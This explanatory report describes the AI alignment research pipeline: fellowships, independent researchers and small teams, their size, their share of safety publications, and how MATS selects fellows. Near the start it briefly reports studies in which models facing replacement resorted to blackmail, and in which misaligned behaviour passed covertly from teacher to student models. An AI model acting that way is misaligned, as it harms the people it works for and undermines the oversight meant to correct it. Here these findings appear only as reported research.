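# Fellowships, independent researchers and small teams in AI alignment research: what they publish, how good it is and what it depends on

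## What the pipeline consists of and how it grew

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. AI companies, universities and a few government bodies employ many of the people who do it, but a growing part of the work comes from people with no permanent post at any of these: fellows on programmes that last a few months, independent researchers who live on grants, and small teams. They mostly study models that larger laboratories have trained. Together with their mentors, funders and tools, they form a pipeline that takes in students and career-changers and produces papers, trained researchers and occasionally new organisations.

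Alignment research is needed because developers train language models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numerical parameters, first so that the model predicts text well and then so that its answers earn high ratings. A model can score well in training while acquiring habits its developers never wanted, so researchers set up situations that would reveal such habits. In one project by fellows at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, researchers placed 16 leading models in simulated companies where they could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict of goals, models from several developers resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail. Another fellows' project found an effect called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model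 trained on those numbers picked up the preference, though only when both had started from the same base model. Misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after researchers rigorously filtered the data.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers computes thousands of intermediate values, and a single value rarely stands for a single idea. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a small network trained to split this activity into many separate features that researchers hope people can interpret. Anthropic's fellows released a related tool that draws attribution graphs, which are partial maps of the steps by which a model reached a given output. A researcher can form a hypothesis from the graph, change the value of one feature and see whether the output changes as expected. This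 work requires access to a model's parameters, so outsiders generally use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Open weights, trained autoencoders, code and datasets are all open artifacts, meaning things released for others to build on.

### Fellows, independent researchers and small teams

A fellowship is a funded programme, usually lasting two to six months, in which a participant does a research project under a mentor. Larger programmes divide their places and projects into streams, each led by one mentor or team. At MATS, a nonprofit that runs the best-known full-time programme, the streams range from interpretability to agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers. Fellows at a company are not its staff. When Anthropic launched its fellowship, it said it would not officially employ the participants. They work mainly with open-source models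 and public interfaces, according to Anthropic's job description.

That definition covers only funded programmes. It includes Algoverse's safety fellowship, for instance, which philanthropic money makes free to participants, but not Algoverse's larger research programme, which charges tuition.

An independent researcher publishes research without a post at a company, university or research institute, often on a personal grant. The MATS Residency, a newer arrangement, combines features of a grant and a job. It pays a salary for 6 to 24 months to people who pursue their own research agenda, and takes up to 30 residents a year (Larkin, 2026, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*).

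Small teams are groups of a few researchers, often founded by former fellows, that do not train their own frontier models. In 2025 the interpretability groups Simplex and Decode Research had about two people each, and Timaeus had eight. Geodesic, which works on monitoring models' written reasoning, had four. Simplex, Timaeus and Apollo Research all came out of MATS. Apollo, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, already had a staff of about 19, too many to count as a small team.

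The three groups overlap with one another and with the institutions they are supposedly outside. *Our Winter 2026 Fellows*, a list from the Cambridge fellowship ERA, includes a doctoral candidate at King's and Imperial College London, a visiting researcher at a Cambridge university laboratory and a member of Anthropic's safeguards team. In one large MATS stream, the "megastream", researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and the nonprofit Redwood Research pitch projects to the fellows, and whoever pitched a project normally becomes its primary mentor. A paper from that stream may have a fellow as first author, a university researcher in the middle and a company employee as last author. Such a paper is both outside work and company work, so anyone counting the pipeline's output has to decide how to classify it.

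### The usual route

Mikhail, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, set out the customary order of programmes in a 2026 roadmap for people who want a technical research job. A software engineer who has never worked with language models would start with two short courses, lasting five and six days, from BlueDot, an organisation that teaches newcomers about AI safety. Next comes ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London. It uses programming exercises to teach deep learning, the transformer architecture that language models use, and interpretability. If she doesn't get a place, she can work through the public curriculum on her own, which matters because many mentors later assume that their fellows know it.

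The third step is an unpaid, part-time online project under a mentor, which she can do alongside her job. The aim is a first solid result, preferably a paper at a major conference. Mikhail expects she will need several such projects in a row. Someone who already has a few machine-learning publications can skip all of this and apply directly to the full-time fellowships. Those are much harder to get into, and Mikhail guesses that they accept 3 to 10% of applicants.

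At MATS the engineer would spend the first weeks choosing a project with her mentor, submit a research plan about halfway through, and present the result at a symposium. After a gap of about two weeks, some fellows begin an extension phase of further funded work, which they often use to finish papers. At MATS this phase lasts 6 to 12 months, and admission depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work so far. About three quarters of fellows continue, according to MATS (2026), whose staff put the extension at roughly 60% of all the time that fellows spend in the programme. For most participants, then, the "12-week" fellowship is a research post of nine months or more. Afterwards the engineer would take a job at a company, a nonprofit or a government institute, apply for a grant to work independently, or start an organisation. MATS alumni have founded more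 than 30 organisations and research teams.

Careers don't always follow the roadmap. One technical fellow in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* had a doctorate and had completed two other full-time fellowships, LASR Labs and MATS, before arriving in Cambridge. Another was still an undergraduate but had already worked with Redwood Research on AI control, the design of safeguards meant to hold even if a model is misaligned. Some people evidently use fellowships as a series of short research jobs, so adding up the programmes' alumni counts these people two or three times.

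### From volunteer camps to company programmes

The pipeline began with volunteers. AI Safety Camp started in 2018 and organized small teams around a research question. In 2020 a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord founded EleutherAI to build open counterparts to GPT-3, a language model whose weights OpenAI had not released. EleutherAI released models whose internals outsiders could study.

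MATS followed in late 2021, at first in connection with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. It settled on a full-time, paid project under an established researcher, a format that most later programmes have adopted. By January 2026 it had supported more than 500 people.

Imitators and variants soon followed. In 2022 PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) began recruiting scientists from other disciplines, and Apart Research began running weekend hackathons whose better entries could be developed into papers. LASR Labs, originally called AI Safety Hub Labs, put participants into teams instead of pairing each with a mentor. It had five teams in 2023, according to a call for applications (Robertson, 2024). ERA set up in Cambridge, and Pivotal in London. LASR Labs, Pivotal, ARENA and Apollo Research all work from the same building, the London Initiative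 for Safe AI.

The part-time tier grew even faster. Student groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford started SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. Kairos, a new field-building organisation, took it over from the spring 2025 round (agucova, 2024, *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!*). That round offered 46 projects, according to SPAR. The autumn 2025 round had more than 80, and the spring 2026 round more than 130. The number rose partly because SPAR now also takes projects on policy, security and biosecurity.

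AI companies then started their own fellowships. Anthropic completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the year before it launched its programme, a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people whose first cohort began in March 2025. It has since shortened the term to four months and greatly increased the intake, and more than 200 fellows had taken part by the autumn of 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot in April 2026, to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. It offers fellows mentors from the company and credits for its public interface, but no access to its internal systems. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that runs its own Astra Fellowship, helps to run both programmes. Its Astra page lists researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic who mentor through their employers' schemes, and OpenAI's fellows can have desks in Constellation's building. The company programmes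 have therefore developed within the existing network, with many of the same mentors and often the same offices.

By 2026, fellowships of this kind were also running far from Berkeley and London. AI Safety South Africa ran a three-month fellowship for ten people in Cape Town that spring, with support from the Cooperative AI Foundation.

### The main programmes in late 2026

The table covers the main technical programmes. Other fellowships, such as GovAI's in London and Washington, prepare people for work on AI governance and policy.

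| Programme | Run by | Length | Places per year | Location | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | MATS Research | 10–12 weeks, plus extension of 6–12 months | 120 in summer 2026; three cohorts a year | Berkeley, London | Full-time |
| Anthropic Fellows | Anthropic | 4 months | About 125 on average since March 2025 (estimate) | San Francisco, London, Ontario, or remote in the US | Full-time |
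| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI | Nearly 5 months | Not announced | Berkeley or remote | Full-time |
| Astra Fellowship | Constellation | 5 months | Not announced | Berkeley | Full-time |
| LASR Labs | LASR Labs | 13 weeks | 36–48 (estimate) | London | Full-time |
| ERA:AI Fellowship | ERA | 10 weeks, plus extension of 6 months or more for some | 50, of whom 16 in technical safety | Cambridge | Full-time |
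| Pivotal Research Fellowship | Pivotal | 9 weeks, plus extension of up to 6 months | About 50 | London | Full-time |
| SPAR | Kairos | 3 months | Over 130 projects in spring 2026 | Remote | 5–20 hours a week |
| AI Safety Camp | AI Safety Camp | About 3 months | Not announced | Remote | Part-time |

The LASR Labs figure assumes that each of the six supervisors it named for winter 2026 led one team of three or four, and that the summer round was as large. The Pivotal figure is based on two 2026 cohorts of about 25 fellows each, one from February to April, which Harvard's career services advertised, and one from June to August. ERA's numbers come from its published lists of fellows for winter and summer 2026. Only a third of those fellows are in its technical safety track, so the size of an "AI safety" fellowship can overstate how many people in it work on technical safety.

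### How many people

MATS described its summer 2026 cohort as its largest ever. If its other two cohorts each year are about the same size or somewhat smaller, MATS takes in 250 to 350 people a year. Anthropic has had about 200 fellows over some nineteen months, an average of about 125 a year, and the current rate must be higher because the first cohort was small. LASR Labs, ERA and Pivotal together add roughly 140 a year. The total is between 500 and 650 full-time places a year, not counting Astra and OpenAI.

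Not all of those places go to alignment research. MATS now has tracks for policy, biosecurity and founding organisations. Anthropic's January 2027 intake includes fellows in machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning, according to a notice from the University of Southern California's Viterbi engineering school. If these places are excluded and people who attend two programmes in a year are counted once, a reasonable guess is that 350 to 500 people a year do technical safety research on a full-time fellowship. SPAR, which is part-time, expected over 200 participants for its 80-odd projects in autumn 2025, and the same ratio would give about 325 in spring 2026. At 5 to 20 hours a week for three months, 325 people would supply only about 25 full-time years of work.

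A public tally of organisations that do technical AI safety research counted about 620 full-time staff in September 2025, with growth of about 21% a year. At that pace, the total would be near 780 by the end of 2026. A year's fellows are equivalent in number to something like half to three quarters of the permanent staff, but most of them are there for only part of the year. Working time is therefore the better comparison for questions about published output. If extension phases are counted at MATS's own ratio, the full-time programmes supply perhaps 150 to 200 person-years of technical research annually, between a fifth and a third of what the permanent staff supply.

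Both the workforce tally and the fellowship estimate are uncertain. The tally's compiler estimated staff numbers from organisations' websites, counted Apart Research twice, and left out most academics and Chinese institutes that work on the same problems under other names. A researcher at one Berkeley centre, which the tally listed with 10 technical staff, replied that it had about 18. Omissions probably outweigh double counting, so the workforce is likely larger than the tally and the fellows' share of it smaller. The fellowship estimate could be off by a third in either direction, mainly because MATS's autumn and winter numbers are guesses. Both totals omit almost all independent researchers on personal grants, because they belong to no cohort and rarely appear on organisations' staff pages.

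## How much published alignment research comes from the pipeline

No published count measures how much fellows, independent researchers and small teams together contribute to the field, but several counts of AI safety papers allow an estimate. These counts put the size of the field at anywhere from 200 to about 45,000 papers, and they use different rules for assigning credit. If a MATS fellow writes a paper with a doctoral student and a mentor from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, the paper is credited to MATS under one rule, to both MATS and DeepMind under another, and partly to the student's university under a third.

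### The conference tracker

The most useful count is a public tracker, released in 2026, of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. It covers all 55,794 papers in their main programmes from 2019 to the summer of 2026, before that year's NeurIPS. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The safety class contains 2,328 papers, 4.2% of the total.

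Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, and 91% of the safety papers date from 2024 or later. Percentages calculated over the whole period therefore mostly reflect the last three years.

The compilers could retrieve the full text of about 2,300 of the safety papers. They searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for names from a list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders they had drawn up. A language model then classified each match as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention, and picked the organisation that seemed to have led the work. This last step, called primary attribution, counts each paper for only one organisation. The compilers also published an any-affiliation count, which credits a paper to every organisation that any of its authors names as an affiliation.

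### Why MATS leads one ranking and DeepMind the other

MATS comes first by primary attribution, with 48 papers. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, has 46 and Google DeepMind has 42. The companies are far ahead when counting all papers with at least one of their researchers as an author, with 107 for DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. Of DeepMind's 107 papers, 65 (61%) were led by another organisation or had no clear leader on the list.

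The rankings differ because the compilers used different rules for companies and fellowships. A company gets primary credit only if its own authors lead the paper, so DeepMind gets no credit for a paper by university researchers with a single DeepMind co-author. A fellowship gets credit for hosting the work even if it is named only in the acknowledgements. A paper with a MATS fellow as first author and a DeepMind mentor as last author therefore counts toward MATS's total but not DeepMind's.

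It is reasonable to credit the fellow's programme, since the first author has usually done most of the work. But the idea for the project often came from the mentor, and primary attribution does not reflect that. The compilers also acknowledge that their classifier was lenient with organisations other than companies. It credited Mila with some papers that Mila's members had only co-authored or mentored, but did not do the same for DeepMind or Anthropic. MATS leads Mila by two papers and DeepMind by six, and a modest change in the rules would erase that lead.

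A single mentor can account for a noticeable part of both totals. Neel Nanda runs DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to work out the computations inside trained models, and also mentors MATS fellows. He reported in a call for applicants, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open (due Aug 29)*, that in three years he had mentored 50 junior researchers and supervised more than 30 MATS papers and 15 papers at top conferences. If all 15 began at MATS and appeared at the tracker's three conferences, they would make up nearly a third of MATS's 48 papers and nearly a quarter of the 65 on which DeepMind took part without leading. The true fractions are probably lower, because some of the 15 may have come from other projects or appeared at other conferences.

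In research on bias in language models, a neighbouring field with no comparable fellowships, companies also rank lower when only first authors are counted. *Whose fairness?* (2026) ranked Google first when all authors were counted, with 15.2% of contributions. Counting only first authors, Google's share was 9.6%, behind Carnegie Mellon at 15.8% and Cornell at 10.5%. First-author output was also spread more evenly across institutions, with a Gini coefficient of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for all authors (the coefficient is 0 when every institution contributes equally and approaches 1 when a single institution contributes everything). Companies seem to join many papers that others lead, whether or not the field has fellowships.

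### What 2% and 26% measure

MATS's 48 papers are about 2% of the roughly 2,300 papers whose text the compilers could search. About 600 of these papers, or 26%, have a confirmed link to at least one organisation or funder on the list. These two figures are not lower and upper limits on the pipeline's share.

The 26% includes papers by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, by established institutes such as Mila, and by university groups whose only link to the pipeline is a grant (the funder Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers). Removing only the papers led by Mila and DeepMind leaves about 510, or 22%, many of them from other companies and institutes.

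The 2% covers only one fellowship. The tracker's written results give no totals for SPAR, LASR Labs, the Anthropic Fellows or any other programme, but DeepMind came third with 42 papers, so no other fellowship can have led more than 42. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers, and fellows do a great deal of it. The written results don't break down organisations by topic, so it is unknown how many of the 657 came from fellowships. Nanda's 15 conference papers would be about 2% of them at most.

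The share of safety papers with a tie to a listed organisation or funder has been falling. In 2026 it was 16%, or 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text. The other 450 or so of the 600 linked papers came from the roughly 1,330 safety papers of 2019 to 2025, which is 34%, so the 2026 share was about half the average for the earlier years. In 2019 alone, 5 of the 9 safety papers were linked, but nine papers are too few to establish a starting point.

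The compilers attribute the decline to safety becoming a mainstream topic. Dedicated organisations publish more each year, but researchers with no tie to them have increased their output much faster. This probably explains most of the decline. Some of it may come from the list itself, since people who compile such lists by hand tend to know older organisations better than new ones, and many fellowships are new.

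The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations. If the misses were spread evenly, dividing the published figures by 0.9 would correct for them. The number of linked papers would rise from 600 to about 670, or 29% of the total. MATS's count would rise from 48 to 53, still about 2% of the total, and the linked share for 2026 would rise from 16% to about 17%.

But the missing papers are unlikely to be spread evenly across types of organisation. A company's name appears on the first page under its employees' names, while a fellowship's may appear only in a note of thanks to a mentor in an appendix, outside the text that the compilers searched. If all of the 67 or so missing papers came from fellowships, the fellowships' share of the field would rise by about three percentage points, which is more than MATS's whole contribution. This is an extreme assumption, but it shows that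 a small error in the overall count could be a large error in the count of fellowship papers.

### Researchers and papers outside the tracker

This kind of count misses almost all independent researchers. An author who lists her affiliation as "Independent" matches no organisation on the list, so she is counted only if she thanks a listed funder. Just 10 papers acknowledge the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals. The nearly 1,700 papers with no link to the list are a mixture of ordinary university and company research and an unknown number of papers by independents. The pipeline's share of conference papers could in principle be higher than 26%, but that would require independents to have written hundreds of papers at highly competitive conferences without a listed affiliation or grant, and there is no sign that they have.

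Much of the pipeline's work never reaches the main programme of a large conference. The tracker leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and forum posts, which its compilers note make up a large part of safety research. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026) report in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* that the workshop, which they helped to run, received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. It received more interpretability papers in 2026 alone than the three conferences had accepted in eight years.

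Submissions are a much looser measure than acceptances, and the organisers rejected 59 of the 801 before review. Single-author papers made up about 9% of submissions in 2024 (about 13 papers) and 24% in 2026 (about 200). Some of these authors must be independent researchers, but others may be doctoral students or company employees. AI tools have also made it easier for anyone to produce a paper alone, so the number of solo papers does not show how many independent researchers submitted.

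The tracker also omits journals, so it doesn't count *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, toward anyone's total. The paper reviews the subfield's unsolved problems. Its first two authors worked at Apollo Research, and their many co-authors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and Harvard, from smaller groups such as Decode Research and EleutherAI, and from MATS. MATS does include the paper in its own list of publications.

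Differences like this explain why the tracker lists 48 MATS papers, while MATS (2026) reported in June 2026 that its participants had co-authored over 200, with more than 12,300 citations in total. MATS counts any paper with a participant among its authors, whoever led it and wherever it appeared, and its fellows also work on policy and security. The tracker includes only safety papers that appeared at one of three conferences and had MATS as the leading organisation. Fewer than a quarter of MATS's papers met all of those conditions.

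### Fellows who count as university researchers

Affiliations are also a problem in studies of who works with whom. A group of doctoral students in the social sciences mapped co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, which had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The students chose the papers by hand to capture what practitioners regard as the canon. They began with landmark papers, followed leads from researchers' pages and forums, and checked the result against four expert reading lists.

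They then drew a network in which two authors are linked if they have written a paper together. For a paper with *n* authors, each pair gets a link of weight 1 divided by the square root of *n* − 1, so the weight is 1 for a paper with two authors and one third for a paper with ten. This keeps papers with very long author lists from dominating the network. A second network linked institutions, with a stronger link when a paper had several authors from each institution.

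More than 95% of the authors belonged to one connected network, and a small group connected much of it. Fewer than 10% of authors had different affiliations on different papers, but they made up over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness, a measure of how often a person lies on the shortest chain of co-authors between two others. Most of these authors were mid-career researchers who had moved between institutions, rather than graduate students who had gone into industry after their first papers. That description fits the pipeline's mentors better than its fellows.

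Elite universities were the most central institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each produced more papers in the sample than any university, but ranked much lower for centrality because so much of their co-authorship was internal.

Ryan Kidd, the co-executive director of MATS, objected that 200 papers were too few and that the sample probably misrepresented the fellowships' role. He pointed out that fellowship programmes borrow mentors from other institutions, so a paper that began in a fellowship may list only its authors' universities and companies. This could make universities look more central than they are. MATS alone had about 185 papers at the time. Kidd estimated that the publication lists of MATS, EleutherAI, Apart, PIBBSS, Pivotal, SPAR, ERA, LASR Labs and similar organisations would together contain 400 to 500 papers, many of them missing from the sample.

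His programme would benefit from a wider count, but his point about affiliations is sound, since some fellows are also PhD candidates who can list their university on a paper. The students agreed that fellows might list their graduate programmes, and that this could partly explain why universities appeared so central. They said they would check how many of their authors had fellowship ties.

The complaint about missing papers is a less convincing criticism of this particular study, because a sample of influential papers should leave out most of the literature, whoever wrote it. If the sample includes few fellowship papers, the students may have overlooked some, or few may have become influential. The sample does not show which, and for the same reason it is not a basis for estimating the fellowships' share of the field's total output. It does provide evidence that affiliations on title pages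 understate the fellowships' part in the work.

### Counts that start from a list of institutions

The difficulty is greater when researchers choose in advance which institutions to study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. Every paper had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or one of six American universities. The universities accounted for 795 papers and the companies for 383. The study was about the neglect of harms from deployed AI products, so it made sense to compare leading companies and universities. But the two totals can't be read as shares of the whole field, because they include no separate count for fellowships or independent researchers.

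The rules for dividing credit also understate the pipeline's share. Strauss and colleagues used fractional counting, under which an institution with two of a paper's four authors gets half a paper. This is fairer than giving every institution full credit, but they counted only one affiliation per author. If an author listed several, they chose one of the eleven institutions in the study over any other, so a fellow who listed both MATS and UC Berkeley was counted only under Berkeley.

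The table applies each method to an imaginary paper with four authors: a fellow who led the work and lists only MATS as an affiliation, a doctoral student who lists MATS and UC Berkeley, an independent researcher, and a mentor from Google DeepMind.

| Method | MATS | Google DeepMind | UC Berkeley | Independent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary attribution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any affiliation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
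| Fractional, as in Strauss and colleagues | 0 | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |
| MATS's own list | 1 | – | – | – |

The fractional method leaves half of the paper uncredited because the other two authors belong to no institution in the study, and no method credits the independent researcher. The paper would not have entered the sample without the student and the mentor.

Strauss and colleagues were surprised by how little the companies and universities in their sample wrote together. The tracker suggests more collaboration, since it lists DeepMind staff on 65 papers that they did not lead. The difference may come partly from the rule of one affiliation per author, which hides a link when someone belongs to both a company and a university. Companies may also do much of their outside collaboration through fellowships and nonprofits, which were not in the sample.

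Fractional counts also can't be compared directly with the totals that programmes publish. Strauss and colleagues credit Anthropic with 8,127 citations for all its research on generative AI, while MATS reports 12,300. Anthropic's figure stops in March 2025 and includes only its authors' share of each paper's citations. MATS's figure runs over a year longer and includes every citation of any paper with a participant among its authors.

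Even a count confined to a few companies can have large gaps. For some of the papers by Anthropic and OpenAI, Strauss and colleagues used data from *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. A reader who checked the IAPS list for DeepMind found about half of the company's mechanistic interpretability work missing. Such counts are even more likely to miss papers by people without an institution than papers from a well-known team at Google.

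### The size of the field

The pipeline's share depends as much on what counts as safety research as on who gets the credit. The broadest count comes from *Still a drop in the bucket*, a report by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. It found about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, or 2% of all AI research. A machine-learning model picked them from a very large database of academic articles, using a deliberately wide definition, and ETO warns that it sometimes includes irrelevant ones.

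A later table, ETO's *AI safety*, covers 2019 to 2024. It attributes 11,829 articles, or 21%, to American institutions, which implies a total of about 56,000. Carnegie Mellon leads with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. The ten most productive companies include the engineering firm Bosch, with 93 articles, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, so the table must cover a lot of work on the reliability of machines and software that has little to do with whether a language model does what its developers intend. MATS's 200 papers would be less than 0.5% of the total.

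Narrower counts differ in whether they include preprints, which are papers posted online before or instead of formal review. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, left them out. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for keywords, had a language model check the matches, and identified 2,874 papers purely on safety. They argued that preprints have not passed peer review, that many would be counted twice because authors post a paper while a conference is considering it, and that no one could gather all the relevant ones without bias.

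Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, instead included preprints, because new safety research often comes out as preprints and blog posts. They took preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers identified in earlier surveys and added them to an existing collection of peer-reviewed work, for a total of 1,780 papers. This covers more of the informal literature, but a first preprint by an unknown fellow is still unlikely to be included unless a listed laboratory or researcher also put it on a website.

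*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a method that depends less on reputation. A forum contributor started with about 350 known papers and collected about 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude then read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently judged to be about safety. Further additions brought the database to nearly 4,000 papers. Unaffiliated authors can get into it by citing the right earlier work. Blog posts and papers missing from the main preprint server are still underrepresented, and the choice of the first 350 papers affects which others are included.

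| Count | Period | How a paper gets in | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authorship study | 2015–2025 | Hand-picked as part of the canon | 200 |
| Strauss and colleagues | January 2020 – March 2025 | An author at one of 11 institutions | 1,178 |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | To July 2025 | Peer-reviewed, or from one of 35 laboratories and researchers | 1,780 |
| Conference tracker | 2019 – summer 2026 | Accepted at one of three conferences | 2,328 |
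| Roytburg and Miller | 2020–2025 | Published at one of 12 conferences | 2,874 |
| *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* | From 2020 | Mostly by citing known safety papers | Close to 4,000 |
| ETO | 2018–2023 | Picked out by a broad classifier | About 45,000 |

### An estimate of the pipeline's share

The figures for MATS can be scaled up to estimate the whole pipeline's share of papers at the leading conferences. MATS led 48 papers in the tracker and had about 185 on its own list when Kidd made his estimate, a ratio of roughly one to four. If the same ratio held for all 400 to 500 papers on the lists he mentioned, the pipeline would have led 105 to 130 of the tracker's papers, or about 5%.

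That estimate could be too high, because several of the other programmes are part-time or take less experienced people, so fewer of their papers may reach the main conferences. It could also be too low. Kidd's examples did not include Anthropic's fellows, the tracker's compilers may have missed fellowship papers amounting to up to three percentage points, and neither source covers independents who belong to no programme. A range of 3 to 10% allows for these errors. The upper end is a judgement, because no one has data on how many independents the compilers missed.

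Fellows' share of working time gives a rough check on their share of papers. On the earlier estimates of person-years, fellows do roughly 16 to 24% of the combined work of fellows and permanent staff at safety organisations. If they also wrote that fraction of the papers linked to safety organisations, they would account for 4 to 6% of all the tracker's safety papers, or 3 to 4% of those from 2026. University groups wrote many of the linked papers but aren't in the staff figures, which makes this estimate too high. But fellows spend most of their time on work meant for publication, while permanent staff have other duties, which would make it too low.

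The share is larger if we include preprints and count every paper with at least one author from the pipeline. Kidd's 400 to 500 papers would be 10 to 13% of the citation-based database of nearly 4,000 if it already contained all of them, or 9 to 11% of the combined total if it contained none. The same calculation with Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 1,780 papers gives 18 to 28%. That range is probably too high, because their collection stops in July 2025 and Kidd's lists had longer to grow. Some papers also appear on more than one programme's list, which inflates Kidd's total.

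People in the pipeline therefore lead about 5% (plausibly 3 to 10%) of the safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences, and contribute to perhaps 10 to 25% of the research literature that AI safety specialists would recognise as part of their field. These counts do not yet include most of the work by the much larger 2026 cohorts, because a project that begins in a fellowship can take a year or more to appear in conference proceedings.

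## How fellows are selected and how well selection predicts performance

For summer 2026, MATS offered places to 126 of its 2,203 applicants (5.7%). It scored applications centrally for the first time, using language models. In earlier rounds, each stream had mostly reviewed its own applicants. Records from those rounds can be used to compare how strong fellows' applications looked with how their mentors later rated them.

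Most of the detail comes from MATS (2026), *MATS fellow selection*, a public website of 31 short analyses dated 10 May 2026. It draws on MATS's internal records for five cohorts and names no author. The author evidently worked with someone called Sanyu, presumably Sanyu Rajakumar, who runs the application process according to his MATS staff page. The methods notes also refer to a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI agent probably did much of the analysis.

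MATS's official pages are consistent with the website's basic numbers. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and MATS's advice to applicants gives a selection rate of about 4–7%. Neither page includes the scoring formula or the findings. The website's written conclusions conflict with its own tables in several places, and the tables are more reliable.

### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

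Applicants began by describing their background and motivation and choosing one or more research tracks. About three quarters chose the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models. A language model then screened out the tenth of applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. In the second stage, language models graded the remaining applications against written criteria, and MATS combined the grades into a single score. Most of those who went forward did so because of a high score. They could then apply to particular streams, whose mentors reviewed the applications, often set tests or held interviews, and ranked the people they wanted. The table uses the figures in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

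| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the language model's screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Went forward to the streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Attracted interest from at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

According to the website's general description of the process, about 600 people go forward to the streams. That is close to the 638 of the 804 who were on the empirical track. The 63 people who were ranked by a stream but got no offer went on a waiting list.

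The language model also advised mentors on whether each applicant suited their stream. According to MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, mentors ranked the applicant in 257 of 9,143 applicant-stream pairings, and the model had recommended 251 of those 257 (97.7%). This is weak evidence that the model chose well, because it had recommended 91% of all pairings. Its advice against applicants was more informative, since mentors ranked the applicant in only 0.7% of the pairings it had advised against, compared with 3% of those it had recommended. Mentors could see the advice, so they may have agreed with the model partly because they followed it.

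### The scoring formula

MATS scored empirical applicants on a scale from 0 to 4:

Score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance is 1.0 if the applicant's research experience directly matches her chosen streams, 0.85 if it is in an adjacent area and 0.60 if it is distant.

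A hypothetical applicant is a software engineer who has published a paper on making image recognition more reliable. She gets 3 for research skills, and her experience counts as adjacent. She gets 2 for machine-learning engineering, 4 for software engineering and 3 for mathematics, so her technical execution score is 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2.8. With 3 for soft skills, her total is (0.50 × 3 × 0.85) + (0.35 × 2.8) + (0.15 × 3), or about 2.7. She would probably have gone forward to the streams, since the average was 2.46 among empirical applicants who did and 1.78 among those whom MATS turned away at that point. If her experience had counted as distant, her total would have been about 2.3. An extra point for research skills would add 0.43 to her total, compared with 0.07 for mathematics.

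MATS chose these weights by judgment. In *Are the composite weights right?*, the website's author used a regression to find the weights that best matched mentors' choices. It gave 57% of the weight to research skills, 23% to mathematics and none to machine-learning engineering. The precise weights evidently matter little, since the gain in accuracy was within the margin of error and weighting all five components equally worked as well as MATS's own formula.

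The usual measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random applicant whom a stream ranked had a higher composite score than a random applicant whom no stream ranked. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for all empirical applicants. That figure is inflated because a low score usually kept people from applying to streams. Among those who applied to streams, the AUC was 0.68, so the score was a moderate predictor of mentors' preferences.

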